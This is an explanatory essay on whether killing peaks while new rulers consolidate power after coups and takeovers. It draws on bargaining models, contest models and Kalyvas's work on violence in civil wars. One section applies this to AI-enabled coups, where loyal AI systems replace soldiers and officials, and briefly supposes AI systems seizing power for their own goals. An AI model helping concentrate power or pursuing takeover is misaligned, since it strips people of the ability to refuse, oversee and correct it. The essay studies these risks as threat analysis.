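# Violence while power is being consolidated, and what it implies for AI-enabled power grabs

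## The phases of a transfer of power and what "dangerous" means

A transfer of power is the passage of control over a state from one person or group to another. Many transfers follow settled rules, such as those for an election or the succession of an heir. In others, a group takes control by force or by breaking the law, and must then keep control against people who might still remove it. Political scientists call this later phase consolidation. A common claim is that killing peaks during consolidation, after the new rulers have seized the top posts but before they are secure in them.

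The reasoning behind the claim is easy to follow. New rulers face rivals who could still remove them but who expect their own chances to shrink. The two sides then face what theorists call a commitment problem: a deal that would suit both fails because both know that one side will be able to break it later. It is harder to say whether history supports the claim, partly because people use it to mean different things and partly because consolidation has no obvious end date. The question now also has practical importance for AI research, because some authors fear that a small group could one day take over a state using AI systems in place of soldiers and officials.

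### Routes to power

Most unlawful takeovers are coups, power grabs by elected leaders, revolutions, or civil war victories. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an open and illegal move by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed by this standard. The definition does not require deaths, and most coup attempts are bloodless.

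An elected leader already in office can take over by seizing powers that the constitution denies to the office. Political scientists call this a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, and Powell and Thyne left 52 such events out of their data because the leader carried them out. In a revolution, large numbers of ordinary people bring the government down. In a civil war, an armed organisation defeats the government's forces.

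How a group takes power affects when people die. A coup can install new rulers before anyone has been hurt, so almost any later violence will make the aftermath look worse than the seizure. A rebel army that fights its way to the capital has already done much of its killing, and the months after its victory may be less violent than the years before. Figures that pool all takeovers therefore depend heavily on how many of each kind they include.

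The route to power also affects how much new rulers have to fear. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, estimate that dictators who forcibly replaced a whole regime, through rebellion, popular uprising or a regime-changing coup, were three to five times less likely to be forced from power than those who rose through an irregular reshuffle inside the ruling group. They argue that a forcible victory shows potential challengers how strong the winner's coalition is, whereas a reshuffle leaves them uncertain. The protection is short-lived, because alliances shift and the victory becomes outdated evidence of the coalition's strength.

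### Four phases, and who can stop the takers in each

During preparation, the people planning to take power recruit allies and position themselves while the current rulers still hold office. The rulers, the police, the courts, the intelligence services, or a recruit who reveals the plan can still stop them.

In the seizure phase, a person or group takes the top positions of power. The outcome now depends on far fewer people, mainly those who command armed units or key offices and must decide, often within hours, whether to join, resist or wait. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 but failed because he could not win support across the military.

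The consolidation phase runs from seizure to secure control, and rivals could still remove the new rulers at any time during it. The most dangerous rivals are usually regime elites, meaning people inside the ruling group, above all commanders of armed forces. Sumner and Gandhi (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, call this a critical period because the elites who bring a dictator to power can also end the dictator's rule. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, gives an example of how quickly elites can act. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey the replacement and controlled the key state buildings within 17 hours. Ordinary people matter in this phase too. Svolik (2012) treats the threat from the masses and the threat from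 fellow elites as separate problems that every dictator has to solve. A ruler may solve one long before the other.

Secure control means that no group at home has a realistic chance of removing the rulers. Foreign armies, assassins and old age can still end their rule. Some rulers never reach secure control, and those who do usually get there gradually. *Trajectories of Consolidation* (Cheung 2024), for example, studies how seemingly weak leaders dismantle the constraints on them piece by piece.

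### Kinds of violence

A purge is the forced removal of regime elites from their posts, with or without killing. Matthews explains in *Political purges and their importance for dictators* that some scholars count only removals that end in jail or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. Matthews splits a purge into two decisions. The ruler first decides whether to demote the target or remove them from the regime. If the target is removed, the ruler then chooses between clemency and punishment, which may mean exile, prison or execution.

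A jump in purges after a takeover is weak evidence of a jump in deaths. Sudduth gathered data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and recorded purges of military and security elites in 320 out of 3,200 leader-years. Sudduth counted dismissing a defence minister with a pension as a purge, just like executing a general, and left out the punishment of officers who had openly resisted a coup while it was under way.

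Violence against the wider population can be selective or indiscriminate. Selective violence targets people for what the perpetrators believe they have done, such as joining a plot or hiding a rebel. The perpetrators may be wrong, so it can still kill innocent people. Indiscriminate violence targets people for the group they belong to. A new ruler who shoots five suspected plotters and one who destroys the plotters' home villages may both be "consolidating" power, but the second will kill orders of magnitude more people.

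### Three claims in one

People who call consolidation the most dangerous phase may mean any of the following:

- Deaths per month reach their peak during consolidation (the rate claim).
- Most of the deaths that a takeover causes fall in consolidation (the total claim).
- Consolidation is the last phase in which anyone can still reverse the outcome (the reversibility claim).

The rate claim and the total claim need not both be true. Suppose, for example, that a ruler takes a year to become secure and then governs for another 20 years.

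| Phase | Length | Deaths per month | Deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 12 months | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Secure control | 240 months | 100 | 24,000 |

The rate claim is true of this ruler, because people die ten times as fast in the first year as later, but the total claim is false, because two thirds of the victims die under secure control. In general, a consolidation period that is n times shorter than the period of secure control accounts for more deaths only if its monthly death rate is more than n times higher. Here the period is 20 times shorter and the rate is only 10 times higher.

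The claim about total deaths also depends on how long the ruler lasts. If the same ruler had died after eight years of secure control, deaths in that phase would have totaled 9,600, and consolidation would have been the deadlier phase, even though nothing about the first year would have changed. Sums across many countries have a similar weakness, because a few very large episodes can decide the result. The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao would weigh heavily in any of them.

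When a phase is very short, its death rate depends heavily on the unit of time. A coup that kills 50 people in a single day has a rate equivalent to 1,500 deaths a month, a higher rate than the consolidation phase in the table. Counted by calendar month, the same coup adds only 50 deaths to the month's total. Anyone who tests the rate claim has to choose the unit of time before looking at the data.

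The reversibility claim could hold even in a takeover that killed nobody. For domestic opponents, it is true by definition, because secure control means that no group at home can realistically remove the rulers. The open questions are how long the chance of reversal lasts and whether it shrinks steadily. Sudduth's results suggest that the chance often does not shrink steadily. Leaders who came in by coup faced a low risk of another coup at first, and the risk then rose quickly.

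### When does consolidation end?

Suppose a historian dates the end of consolidation to the month when the killing subsided. Every violent month then falls within the consolidation phase, so no evidence could disprove the rate claim. If a massacre occurred in the ruler's ninth year, the historian could reply that the ruler was evidently still insecure. This reasoning is circular because it uses violence to define the phase that is supposed to explain the violence.

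The same mistake can run in the opposite direction. Sudduth argues that a leader needs complete control of the secret police or similar bodies to carry out a large violent purge, and so treats a dictator who can organise one as having already consolidated power. That is a reasonable way to limit a study of gradual, mostly non-lethal purges. But as a general rule for dating the phases, it would place the bloodiest purges in the period of secure control by definition, making it hard for the rate claim to come out true. A fair test needs a marker of security that uses no information about violence. Researchers have three main candidates.

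Years in office are the simplest measure, and they don't depend on how much killing there is. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and the same year in office can fall in different phases for different rulers. In Sudduth's data, leaders who had not come to power by coup faced their highest risk of a coup early on, the reverse of the pattern for coup leaders. If an elected leader turns against the constitution in a second term, the count starts years before the takeover. There is also a selection effect, because weak rulers lose power early and those who reach a tenth year may have been strong from the beginning.

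Estimated coup risk comes closer to what the definition of secure control requires. Sudduth fitted a statistical model to successful coups, used it to predict each leader's chance of losing office to a coup in a given year, and compared that estimate with the median for the leader's country. The model's inputs include income, military spending, regime type and the leader's time in office, so the estimate is not fully independent of the simple count of years. The estimate also covers only coups, and a ruler safe from the army may still face a rebellion. A low estimate may also reflect temporary weakness among the elites, as in the months after a successful coup, rather than lasting security.

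Powell and Thyne exclude reports of plots because governments have reason to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. Replacing the model with a count of reported plots would therefore bring back the circularity, since the count would tend to rise whenever a government wanted an excuse for a crackdown.

Control of appointments is the third marker. If one person decides who commands the army and who sits on the party's executive committee, rivals have few means of challenging that person. *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (Wright) uses historical data on dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate several traits, including personalism, the degree to which one ruler rather than a party or junta controls appointments, policy and the security forces. The estimate can change from year to year, unlike a fixed label such as "military regime". However, several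 indices of personalism include military purges, so a researcher who uses one to date consolidation has to remove the purges first. No single index is generally accepted either, and *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) uses six side by side to study economic growth. A party or junta can also be secure as a group while no member dominates the rest, so a regime that scores low on personalism may still face no domestic threat.

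In Libya, different markers give very different dates for the end of consolidation. Muammar Gaddafi took power in a coup in September 1969 and chaired a council of twelve officers. A five-year cut-off would end the consolidation phase in 1974. In 1975, members of the council and several army officers tried to overthrow Gaddafi. He then cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977 and filled sensitive security posts with members of the Gaddafi tribe. If control of appointments is the marker, the phase would end sometime in those years. But coup attempts continued, one by an air force unit in 1980 and another in 1993. A killing in 1978 could therefore count as violence during consolidation or under secure control, depending on the marker. Results are much more trustworthy if they hold under more than one marker.

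### Why the question matters for AI

During consolidation, nearly everyone who can stop a new ruler is someone whose cooperation the ruler needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the premise that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work while remaining loyal to one person, and that after a coup the new ruler could replace even close allies. If so, an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group relies on advanced AI to seize power, might have a very short consolidation phase. A related question for an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power in pursuit of their own goals, is how long the systems would still need human help.

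The phases carry over fairly well to recent work on these risks. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, distinguishes the acquisition of power, the disempowerment of the majority, and an entrenchment that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The phases fit less well when power shifts slowly. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could gain control over political and economic decisions through gradual changes as well as deliberate power grabs. A gradual shift may have no seizure of power that can be dated, and without one we cannot say when consolidation began or compare its death rate with that of any other phase.

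## Why rapid shifts of power lead to fighting

Rivals for control of a state could usually both do better by making a deal than by fighting. The commitment problem is one of the leading explanations of why they sometimes fight anyway, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect violence during consolidation. Political scientists developed much of the theory to explain wars between states, then applied it to coups and civil wars. Its central prediction is that fighting breaks out when power shifts quickly from one side to the other, and that insecurity alone is not enough to cause it.

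### The puzzle of costly fighting

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, so each expects 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4. A side's expectation of gaining from a fight therefore does little to explain why it fought, because it could have gained more from one of these splits. An explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from agreeing on one.

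Fearon finds two convincing obstacles to a peaceful settlement. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. The second is the commitment problem. Fearon also considers a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, such as which prince sits on a throne. Struggles for power often involve such a prize, since a country has only one presidency.

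But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize is really another commitment problem. The rivals could draw lots for the presidency, with the same odds as a fight. Each would then have an even chance of a prize worth 1, instead of one that fighting had reduced to 0.8. The loser of the draw, though, would still have an army and no reason to respect the result.

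### Promises that a stronger side would break

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) identifies a common mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. One side is weak now but expects to grow stronger. To avoid a fight, it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting today. It can't hand over that much at once, so it has to promise more concessions later. By then, it will be strong enough to break that promise. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

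In Fearon's version, which concerns preventive war between states, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. For a faction losing influence under a new ruler, that peace might mean the loss of office, property or freedom. Fighting can start this way even if neither side is irrational or mistaken about the other, and even if the declining side doesn't fear a massacre.

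One model Powell examines, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, applies this logic to coups. A poor majority governs, and a rich elite can overthrow it with little loss to itself only during an economic crisis. The majority would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes for years. But the elite has little reason to trust that promise, because the crisis will probably end soon, and once the threat of a coup has passed, the majority will want to raise taxes. The elite therefore stages a coup during the crisis. In Fearon's later model of civil war, rebels fight when the government is temporarily weak because they expect it to recover. A government that has just seized power may also be weak at first, while its forces are disorganised, and expected to grow stronger within a year.

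### The condition, step by step

A simplified version of a model from Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* makes the argument exact. A government and an opposition share benefits worth 1 unit per period, forever. Both value a unit next period at δ times a unit today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

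In each period the government makes an offer, and the opposition accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on, but fighting destroys a share d of all present and future benefits. The opposition would win with probability p if it fought today and with probability q if it fought in any later period.

1. Fighting today is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the opposition.
2. From the next period, fighting is worth only q(1 − d)/(1 − δ). The government will then offer no more than this, because the opposition has no better alternative.
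3. The most the government can hand over today is the whole unit. Accepting it is therefore worth 1 + δq(1 − d)/(1 − δ), counting today's unit and the discounted value of what follows.
4. The opposition fights if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amount in step 3. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for a fight:

(1 − d)(p − δq) > 1 − δ

Suppose that δ = 0.9, d = 0.2 and p = 0.5. The stream of benefits is worth 10 units, a fight would leave 8 of them, and the opposition can expect 4 by fighting today. If its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.328 and the right side is 0.1, so the opposition fights. Even if the government gave it everything today, it would receive 1 unit now and 0.72 in discounted future benefits, a total of 1.72, which is less than the 4 it expects from fighting.

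If the opposition's chance of winning is about to fall only to 0.45, the left side is 0.076, which is less than 0.1. The government can therefore buy the opposition off with 0.76 of today's unit, and the opposition does not fight.

In the first case, fighting leaves both sides worse off than an equal split in every period, which would give each 5 units instead of the 4 it expects from the fight. But next period the government could cut the opposition's share from 0.5 to 0.08, and the opposition would gain nothing by resisting.

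Once the opposition's chance of winning stops changing, q equals p and the condition reduces to (1 − d)p > 1, which is impossible because neither 1 − d nor p can be greater than 1. Powell's 2004 article proves more generally that the inefficiency condition never holds when the strategic situation stays the same from period to period. A standoff between two armed factions can therefore stay peaceful even though neither is secure. The condition also cannot explain killing by a ruler whose rivals are already powerless and will remain so.

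### How fast is too fast?

The same loss of power can be peaceful or violent depending on how long it takes. The table uses the numbers above and spreads the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 evenly over different numbers of periods. The government can pay at most 1 unit in any period, and the first payment is always the largest.

| Periods taken | Fall per period | Payment needed in first period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
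| 1 | 0.40 | 3.28 | Fight |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.84 | Fight |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.12 | Fight |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.98 | Deal |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.76 | Deal |

When the decline takes five periods, the opposition still ends up with an 8% share. It accepts because it receives almost everything at the start, while it is still dangerous. Whether it accepts depends on how quickly power shifts relative to how quickly the government can compensate it.

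A concession can itself cause a rapid shift of power, for example if the opposition gives up command of the garrison in the capital. Powell's 2006 article discusses a model by Fearon in which one side keeps demanding territory that would help it win a future war. If each piece of territory changes the balance of power only slightly, the other side keeps conceding without a fight. Bargaining can break down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply. In Powell's version of the model, the shift must be at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain, where d is the share of the benefits that a fight would destroy. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the threshold is a shift of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. A faction might therefore surrender minor posts one by one but fight over the garrison.

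The thresholds above assume that the government will always dictate terms. Powell's 2006 article gives a stricter test for when the opposition will fight under any bargaining rules, because it assumes the opposition keeps everything except what the government could secure by fighting. After the opposition's chance falls to 0.1, the government could secure 7.2 of the 10 units, leaving at most 2.8 for the opposition. Together with everything today, that is worth 3.52 in present terms, less than the 4 the opposition expects from fighting now, so it still fights. If fighting destroyed 25% of the benefits instead of 20%, the stricter test would no longer be met. At 20%, it is met only if the opposition's chance falls below about 0.17, compared with a threshold of about 0.42 when the government dictates terms. If the chance falls to a value between those two, whether the opposition fights depends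 on the bargaining rules.

### When the government chooses the speed

The shifts of power discussed so far have had causes outside the new rulers' control. But new rulers often control how fast power shifts, because they decide how quickly to disarm militias or take over rival army units. If a fast shift would provoke a fight, they could slow down.

Powell (2013), in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, models this choice. In every period, the government decides how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to consolidate its own power. The opposition can accept the offer and let consolidation go ahead, or fight to disrupt it. Powell uses "coercive power" to mean, roughly, the government's ability to weaken the opposition by lowering its payoff from fighting. In the model, a government with this power always tries to disarm the opposition.

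How the government consolidates power depends on the size of the "contingent spoils", the extra benefits that begin once one side has a monopoly on violence and greater security allows the economy to grow. If these spoils are small, the government pays its opponents to accept disarmament and disarms them as fast as it can without provoking a fight. If they are large, the government tries to defeat its opponents militarily, because disarming them slowly would delay the spoils.

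The earlier numbers illustrate the peaceful speed limit, although they come from a simpler model. The fastest peaceful path lowers the opposition's chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.11 and finally zero. The government hands over all the benefits for four periods, most of them in the fifth, and none after that. If a period is a year, peaceful consolidation takes five years, during which the new rulers give up nearly everything they have just won. A government that needs the money sooner, perhaps to pay its own supporters, may not be able to wait that long.

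The model therefore implies that violent consolidation is partly a choice. A ruler who could consolidate power slowly but still provokes a fight must have some reason to hurry. *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) uses a related model to explain why fighting can persist, end in a settlement and later start again. In that model, fighting occurs when power is shifting rapidly, partly because fighting can prevent an unfavourable shift.

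Disarmament may sometimes reduce resistance rather than provoke it. Zhukov (2016) used declassified archives to study the Soviet government's campaigns in the North Caucasus and found that disarming the population significantly reduced rebel violence, both locally and across the region, in the short and long term. The government was most likely to disarm people where poor intelligence and the risk of a backlash limited its other means of coercion. The study covers an established state facing an insurgency and measures only violence by rebels, but it suggests that disarmament can succeed by leaving opponents unable to fight, even if they get nothing in return.

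### Why the rising side might attack

The basic argument predicts that the weakening side will start the fight, because the side gaining power should prefer to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, raise this as an objection to the models of Fearon and Powell, pointing out that rising states such as Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War. The prediction also makes massacres by new rulers harder to explain. The basic model explains a revolt by army officers who are about to lose their commands better than it explains a ruler's decision to shoot them. Contingent spoils give the ruler one motive, and related models provide others.

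The advantage of surprise can also lead to fighting. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Powell treats this as another shift of power, because a side that decides to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose a fight destroys a fifth of the benefits and both sides are patient. Peace then breaks down if a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. The stronger side is also tempted to strike first. Fearon doubts that surprise alone causes many wars between states, but it may matter more in a capital city, where an army can take the key buildings in a day.

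A ruler may also fight to avoid paying indefinitely for troops to deter an armed rival. Powell's 2006 article shows that a government may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. This motive does not require a shift of power, so it could also produce violence in a stable standoff.

New rulers may also choose to fight abroad. In another model in the same article, the faction in power can accept a settlement with a foreign state or go to war. It may choose war, even though a settlement would leave more for the country as a whole, if victory would improve its chances of staying in power enough. Its domestic rivals would be willing to promise it a generous share after a settlement, but they could break that promise if they later took power.

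### What the result depends on

The condition proves that well-informed, self-interested rivals can end up fighting solely because power is shifting too fast, but not that most takeovers happen this way. The worked example assumes that both sides know exactly how strong they are and will be, and care only about their expected share of the benefits. It also assumes that no outsider can lend money or enforce a deal, and that a single fight settles the outcome permanently. "Fighting" covers any costly use of power, including a bloodless coup, so the share d measures lost benefits and is not a direct measure of deaths.

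The models also don't explain what causes large, sudden shifts in power. Powell (2004) notes that differences in economic growth are probably too small to cause war between states in this way. A side that sees its position weakening could also slow the decline by spending more on weapons. Shifts may be larger in domestic takeovers. Powell points out that when there are three actors, one of them changing sides can transform the balance between the other two. In a coup, that actor might be a single garrison commander. A ruler who replaces that commander can suddenly weaken the opposition, which is why Sudduth treats the timing of purges as a similar problem.

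The evidence is less developed than the theory, and Powell calls the practical importance of shifting power "an open question". He reports that the strongest statistical support comes from American state legislatures, where politicians who expect to lose power adopt rules that make their policies harder to reverse. That fits the theory, but he thinks it has limited relevance to places with weak institutions. Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin examined 30 civil wars chosen at random from 139 that had begun since 1945. Changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of a war, and most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself. This shows that outside shifts matter for how wars end, but it does not directly test whether rapid shifts start them.

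### Private information as a rival explanation

Rivals may also fight because they disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even. Fearon explains that Japan had better information but could not easily share it, because the Russians would have had little reason to believe Japanese claims and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work. A new ruler and a suspicious general have much the same problem. Each has reason to exaggerate how many units would obey their orders, and neither can prove the real number without showing where those units are.

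Powell doubts that such uncertainty can explain long conflicts. A quarter of civil wars last at least ten years, and after a few years of combat both sides usually have a good idea of what the other can do. But Powell accepts that uncertainty may explain why fighting starts. Consolidation is often short and comes when people know least about who supports the new rulers. Uncertainty and the commitment problem therefore both predict a burst of violence soon after a seizure, so such violence is weak evidence for the commitment problem.

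The two causes differ more clearly in what should happen as the rivals learn about each other. Better information should make a deal easier if the cause is uncertainty, but it can make fighting more likely if the cause is a coming shift of power, since a faction that becomes sure it will soon be helpless has more reason to fight now. The two causes can also occur together, but even then predictions will be imperfect. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by Erik Gartzke, argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly random.

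### Guarantees, exile and shared power

A remedy for broken promises has to give the weakening side something it can keep. Fearon's analysis suggests having a third party enforce the deal. In the worked example, the opposition would accept slightly more than 0.4 units per period if someone could make the government keep paying. The government would still get almost 6 units, compared with the 4 it expects from fighting. But the guarantor has to stay willing and able to act after the opposition has disarmed, so a peacekeeping force that leaves after one period would not solve the problem.

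A payment up front can replace a guarantee. When the opposition's chance is about to fall to 0.1, it needs a payment of 3.28 units today, and the government has only 1. If the government could borrow the other 2.28 or receive them as foreign aid, it could pay the full amount and avoid a fight. Powell mentions access to capital markets and outside assistance as ways to ease this constraint.

Exile can work in a similar way, because a rival who leaves with money and protection abroad no longer depends on the new government's goodwill. But the protection is only as reliable as the host country. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, went into exile in Nigeria in 2003 as rebels attacked the capital, and three years later Nigeria gave him up for trial. Exile also does little for the thousands of soldiers and officials who have to stay behind, and the new government may fear that the exiled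 leader will return with an army.

An amnesty is weaker still if only the new government enforces it, because the side promising not to punish people will later be strong enough to do so. The promise becomes more credible if courts or foreign governments can penalize the rulers for breaking it, or if the people it covers keep some power.

Power-sharing is meant to let a rival keep some power. In *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015), rulers make their promises credible by giving more people a stake in the existing order, so that more people will defend it. A ruler could also slow the shift in power directly. Fearon notes that a rising side may gain by giving up some of its new strength, since this can remove its rival's reason to attack. For instance, a new president might leave a rival's troops under their existing commanders.

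Paine shows why rulers may refuse to share power. An opposition with more coercive power can defend its share of a deal, but it can also overthrow the ruler more easily, and it can't always credibly promise not to. Sharing power then shifts the commitment problem from the ruler to the opposition. A ruler who fears being overthrown may keep all the power even if doing so triggers a revolt.

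## Violence where control is divided

When rivals fail to reach a deal, how much violence follows may depend on how evenly matched they are. In a simple economic model of contests, violence is worst when neither side has an advantage. But research on civil wars suggests that killings of civilians often peak where one side is dominant but has not driven out its rival. This difference matters for consolidation because a new ruler usually starts with partial control and tries to extend it.

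### How hard each side fights

Contest models explain how much effort rivals put into a fight, while the bargaining models in the previous section explain when they fight. Economists developed contest models largely to study lobbying, in which rivals spend money to win a favour from the government. Early versions, which go back to a 1980 paper by Gordon Tullock, assumed identical contestants. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) explains that economists later added differences in strength, usually by multiplying one side's effort.

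Suppose a ruler and a rival compete for a prize worth V. The ruler spends effort x, the rival spends effort y, and each unit of the ruler's effort counts θ times as much as a unit of the rival's. The ruler wins with probability θx/(θx + y).

1. The ruler's expected gain is Vθx/(θx + y) − x. The ruler stops adding effort when one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when Vθy/(θx + y)² = 1.
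2. The rival's expected gain is Vy/(θx + y) − y, and the same reasoning gives Vθx/(θx + y)² = 1.
3. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, so the two sides spend the same amount however unequal they are.
4. Replacing y with x and solving gives x = Vθ/(1 + θ)².

| Ruler's advantage (θ) | Effort by each side | Ruler's chance of winning | Ruler's effective force (θx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% | 0.25V |
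| 9 | 0.09V | 90% | 0.81V |
| 99 | about 0.01V | 99% | 0.98V |

Rivals put the most effort into a conflict when they are evenly matched and almost none when one side dominates. A badly outmatched rival gains little by trying harder, so it makes little effort and the ruler has little to overcome.

This is weak evidence about deaths, as the last column shows. If the ruler's advantage comes from better weapons, deaths may depend less on what the ruler spends than on the force that reaches the victims, which rises with dominance. In the model, both sides also spend something in every case, so it can't represent an armed standoff in which nobody fights.

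The result also depends on how the model represents strength. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compared widely used contest models and found only one, apart from mathematically equivalent versions, in which inequality makes both sides cut their effort. In another of their models, the stronger side has a lower cost per unit of effort. If its cost is a ninth of its rival's, total effort is 0.9V, compared with 0.5V when both face the full cost. In *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak give one side a head start and find that the weaker side puts in more effort than the stronger one but still wins less often. People also behave less predictably than the basic model implies. In the experiments in *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021), disadvantaged players tended either to give up or to match their opponents.

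### Why killing depends on informers

A side that wants to kill its enemies selectively has to know who they are, a problem that a contest model leaves out by treating force as something a side can simply buy. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) builds a theory of violence against civilians on this problem. Armed groups want to stop civilians from defecting, Kalyvas's term for helping the other side. Neighbours often know who the defectors are, but informing on them is dangerous, because a victim's family can report the informer to the rival group. One Greek villager told Kalyvas that, because partisans were still roaming around the village, he never denounced the leftists who had caused his uncle's death.

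In the theory, a villager informs only if the satisfaction of getting rid of a local enemy outweighs the risk of dying in retaliation. Kalyvas's simulation assigns the satisfaction a value of 33 and the villager's own death a value of −100, so the villager informs only if the chance of retaliation is below about a third. An armed group that dominates a village can keep the risk that low for its informers. Where two groups have equal control, neither can, so villagers stay silent. Kalyvas assumes that the risk under equal control is high enough to silence them, so the theory would not predict calm where informers could easily stay anonymous.

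Where one group has complete control, villagers can inform safely, but they have little to report because few people dare to defect, and most accusations are false. A group with very little control has many enemies and no informers, so any violence it uses is likely to be indiscriminate. Indiscriminate violence tends to backfire, because people who expect to suffer whatever they do have a reason to seek protection from the other side.

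Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones of control.

| Zone | Who controls it | Who informs | Predicted killing of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, completely | Few people, mostly with false reports | Little by the government; any rebel violence is indiscriminate |
| 2 | Mainly the government | Government supporters | Selective killing by the government |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Almost nobody | Little by either side |
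| 4 | Mainly the rebels | Rebel supporters | Selective killing by the rebels |
| 5 | Rebels, completely | Few people, mostly with false reports | Little by the rebels; any government violence is indiscriminate |

Kalyvas placed a village in zone 3 if, for example, government troops had a permanent garrison there but could not move freely at night, and officials usually slept elsewhere. Many people in such a village help both sides. Kalyvas nevertheless expects these places to be "oases of peace", whereas the basic contest model predicts the greatest effort there.

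*Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) reduces the argument to two thresholds. A group's level of control, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is also its chance of correctly identifying a defector. The group loses s if a defection succeeds. If it kills an innocent person, the real defector escapes and the group loses a further c. Killing a suspect is therefore worthwhile only if α is above c/(s + c). A disloyal civilian gains r from defecting safely and loses 1 if the group kills them, so they defect only if α is no higher than r/(1 + r). Killing therefore occurs only when α is between the two thresholds.

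With s = 0.3, c = 0.2 and r = 4, the group kills when its control is between 0.4 and 0.8. If c, the group's loss from killing the wrong person, is only 0.05, the lower threshold falls to about 0.14, where roughly six out of seven suspects would be innocent. A group that loses little from such mistakes will therefore kill even where it has very little information.

### Tests in Greece and Vietnam

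Kalyvas first tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, using the civil war that began under German occupation in 1943. *Empirics II*, the book's chapter on the region, compares about seventy villages. Kalyvas used interviews, court archives and other sources to reconstruct who controlled each village and what happened there. The results broadly supported the theory.

Some villages had less violence than the theory predicted, apparently because people who had protected each other earlier in the war kept doing so even after informing became safe. Others had more, which Kalyvas attributes to revenge, mostly where the avengers had little to fear.

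For comparison, Kalyvas studied Almopia, a similar but ethnically divided region in northern Greece. *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his report on the project, describes considerably less widespread violence there, despite ethnic hostility. The difference seems mainly due to how the two sides fought, including the government's ability to move people out of the mountains and closer to well-defended towns. The amount of killing can therefore vary widely for reasons outside the theory. Kalyvas also warns against generalising from the two regions.

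The Vietnam War offered a much larger test. The US Department of Defense's Hamlet Evaluation System rated the security of hamlets across South Vietnam monthly and quarterly. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, compared these ratings with violence against civilians. Selective killing by the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, was much more common in hamlets they mostly but not fully controlled than in any others. Their opponents bombed and shelled most heavily where the Vietcong had full control. Contested hamlets had relatively little violence of either kind. These findings fit the theory, although the ratings came from one side in the war.

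Kikuta and colleagues argue that studies of this kind, including Kalyvas's own, probably exaggerate the effect of partial control, because armed groups often choose how much control to accept. In data the researchers cite for Africa from 2019 to 2023, 34% of territorial transfers involved no violence. A group that can punish defectors effectively has a reason to settle for partial control, while one that expects to do better in battle will fight for the whole area. So partial control is most common where killing defectors already worked well.

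### Where later studies disagree

*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviews later tests of the theory, several of which found selective killing where the theory does not expect it. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively in neighbourhoods that rebels almost controlled. The paramilitaries got their information mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides, not from residents. They also killed to run protection rackets and enforce codes of conduct, neither of which had much to do with stopping defection. The rebels relied more on kidnapping and seizing property, so a count of killings understates their violence.

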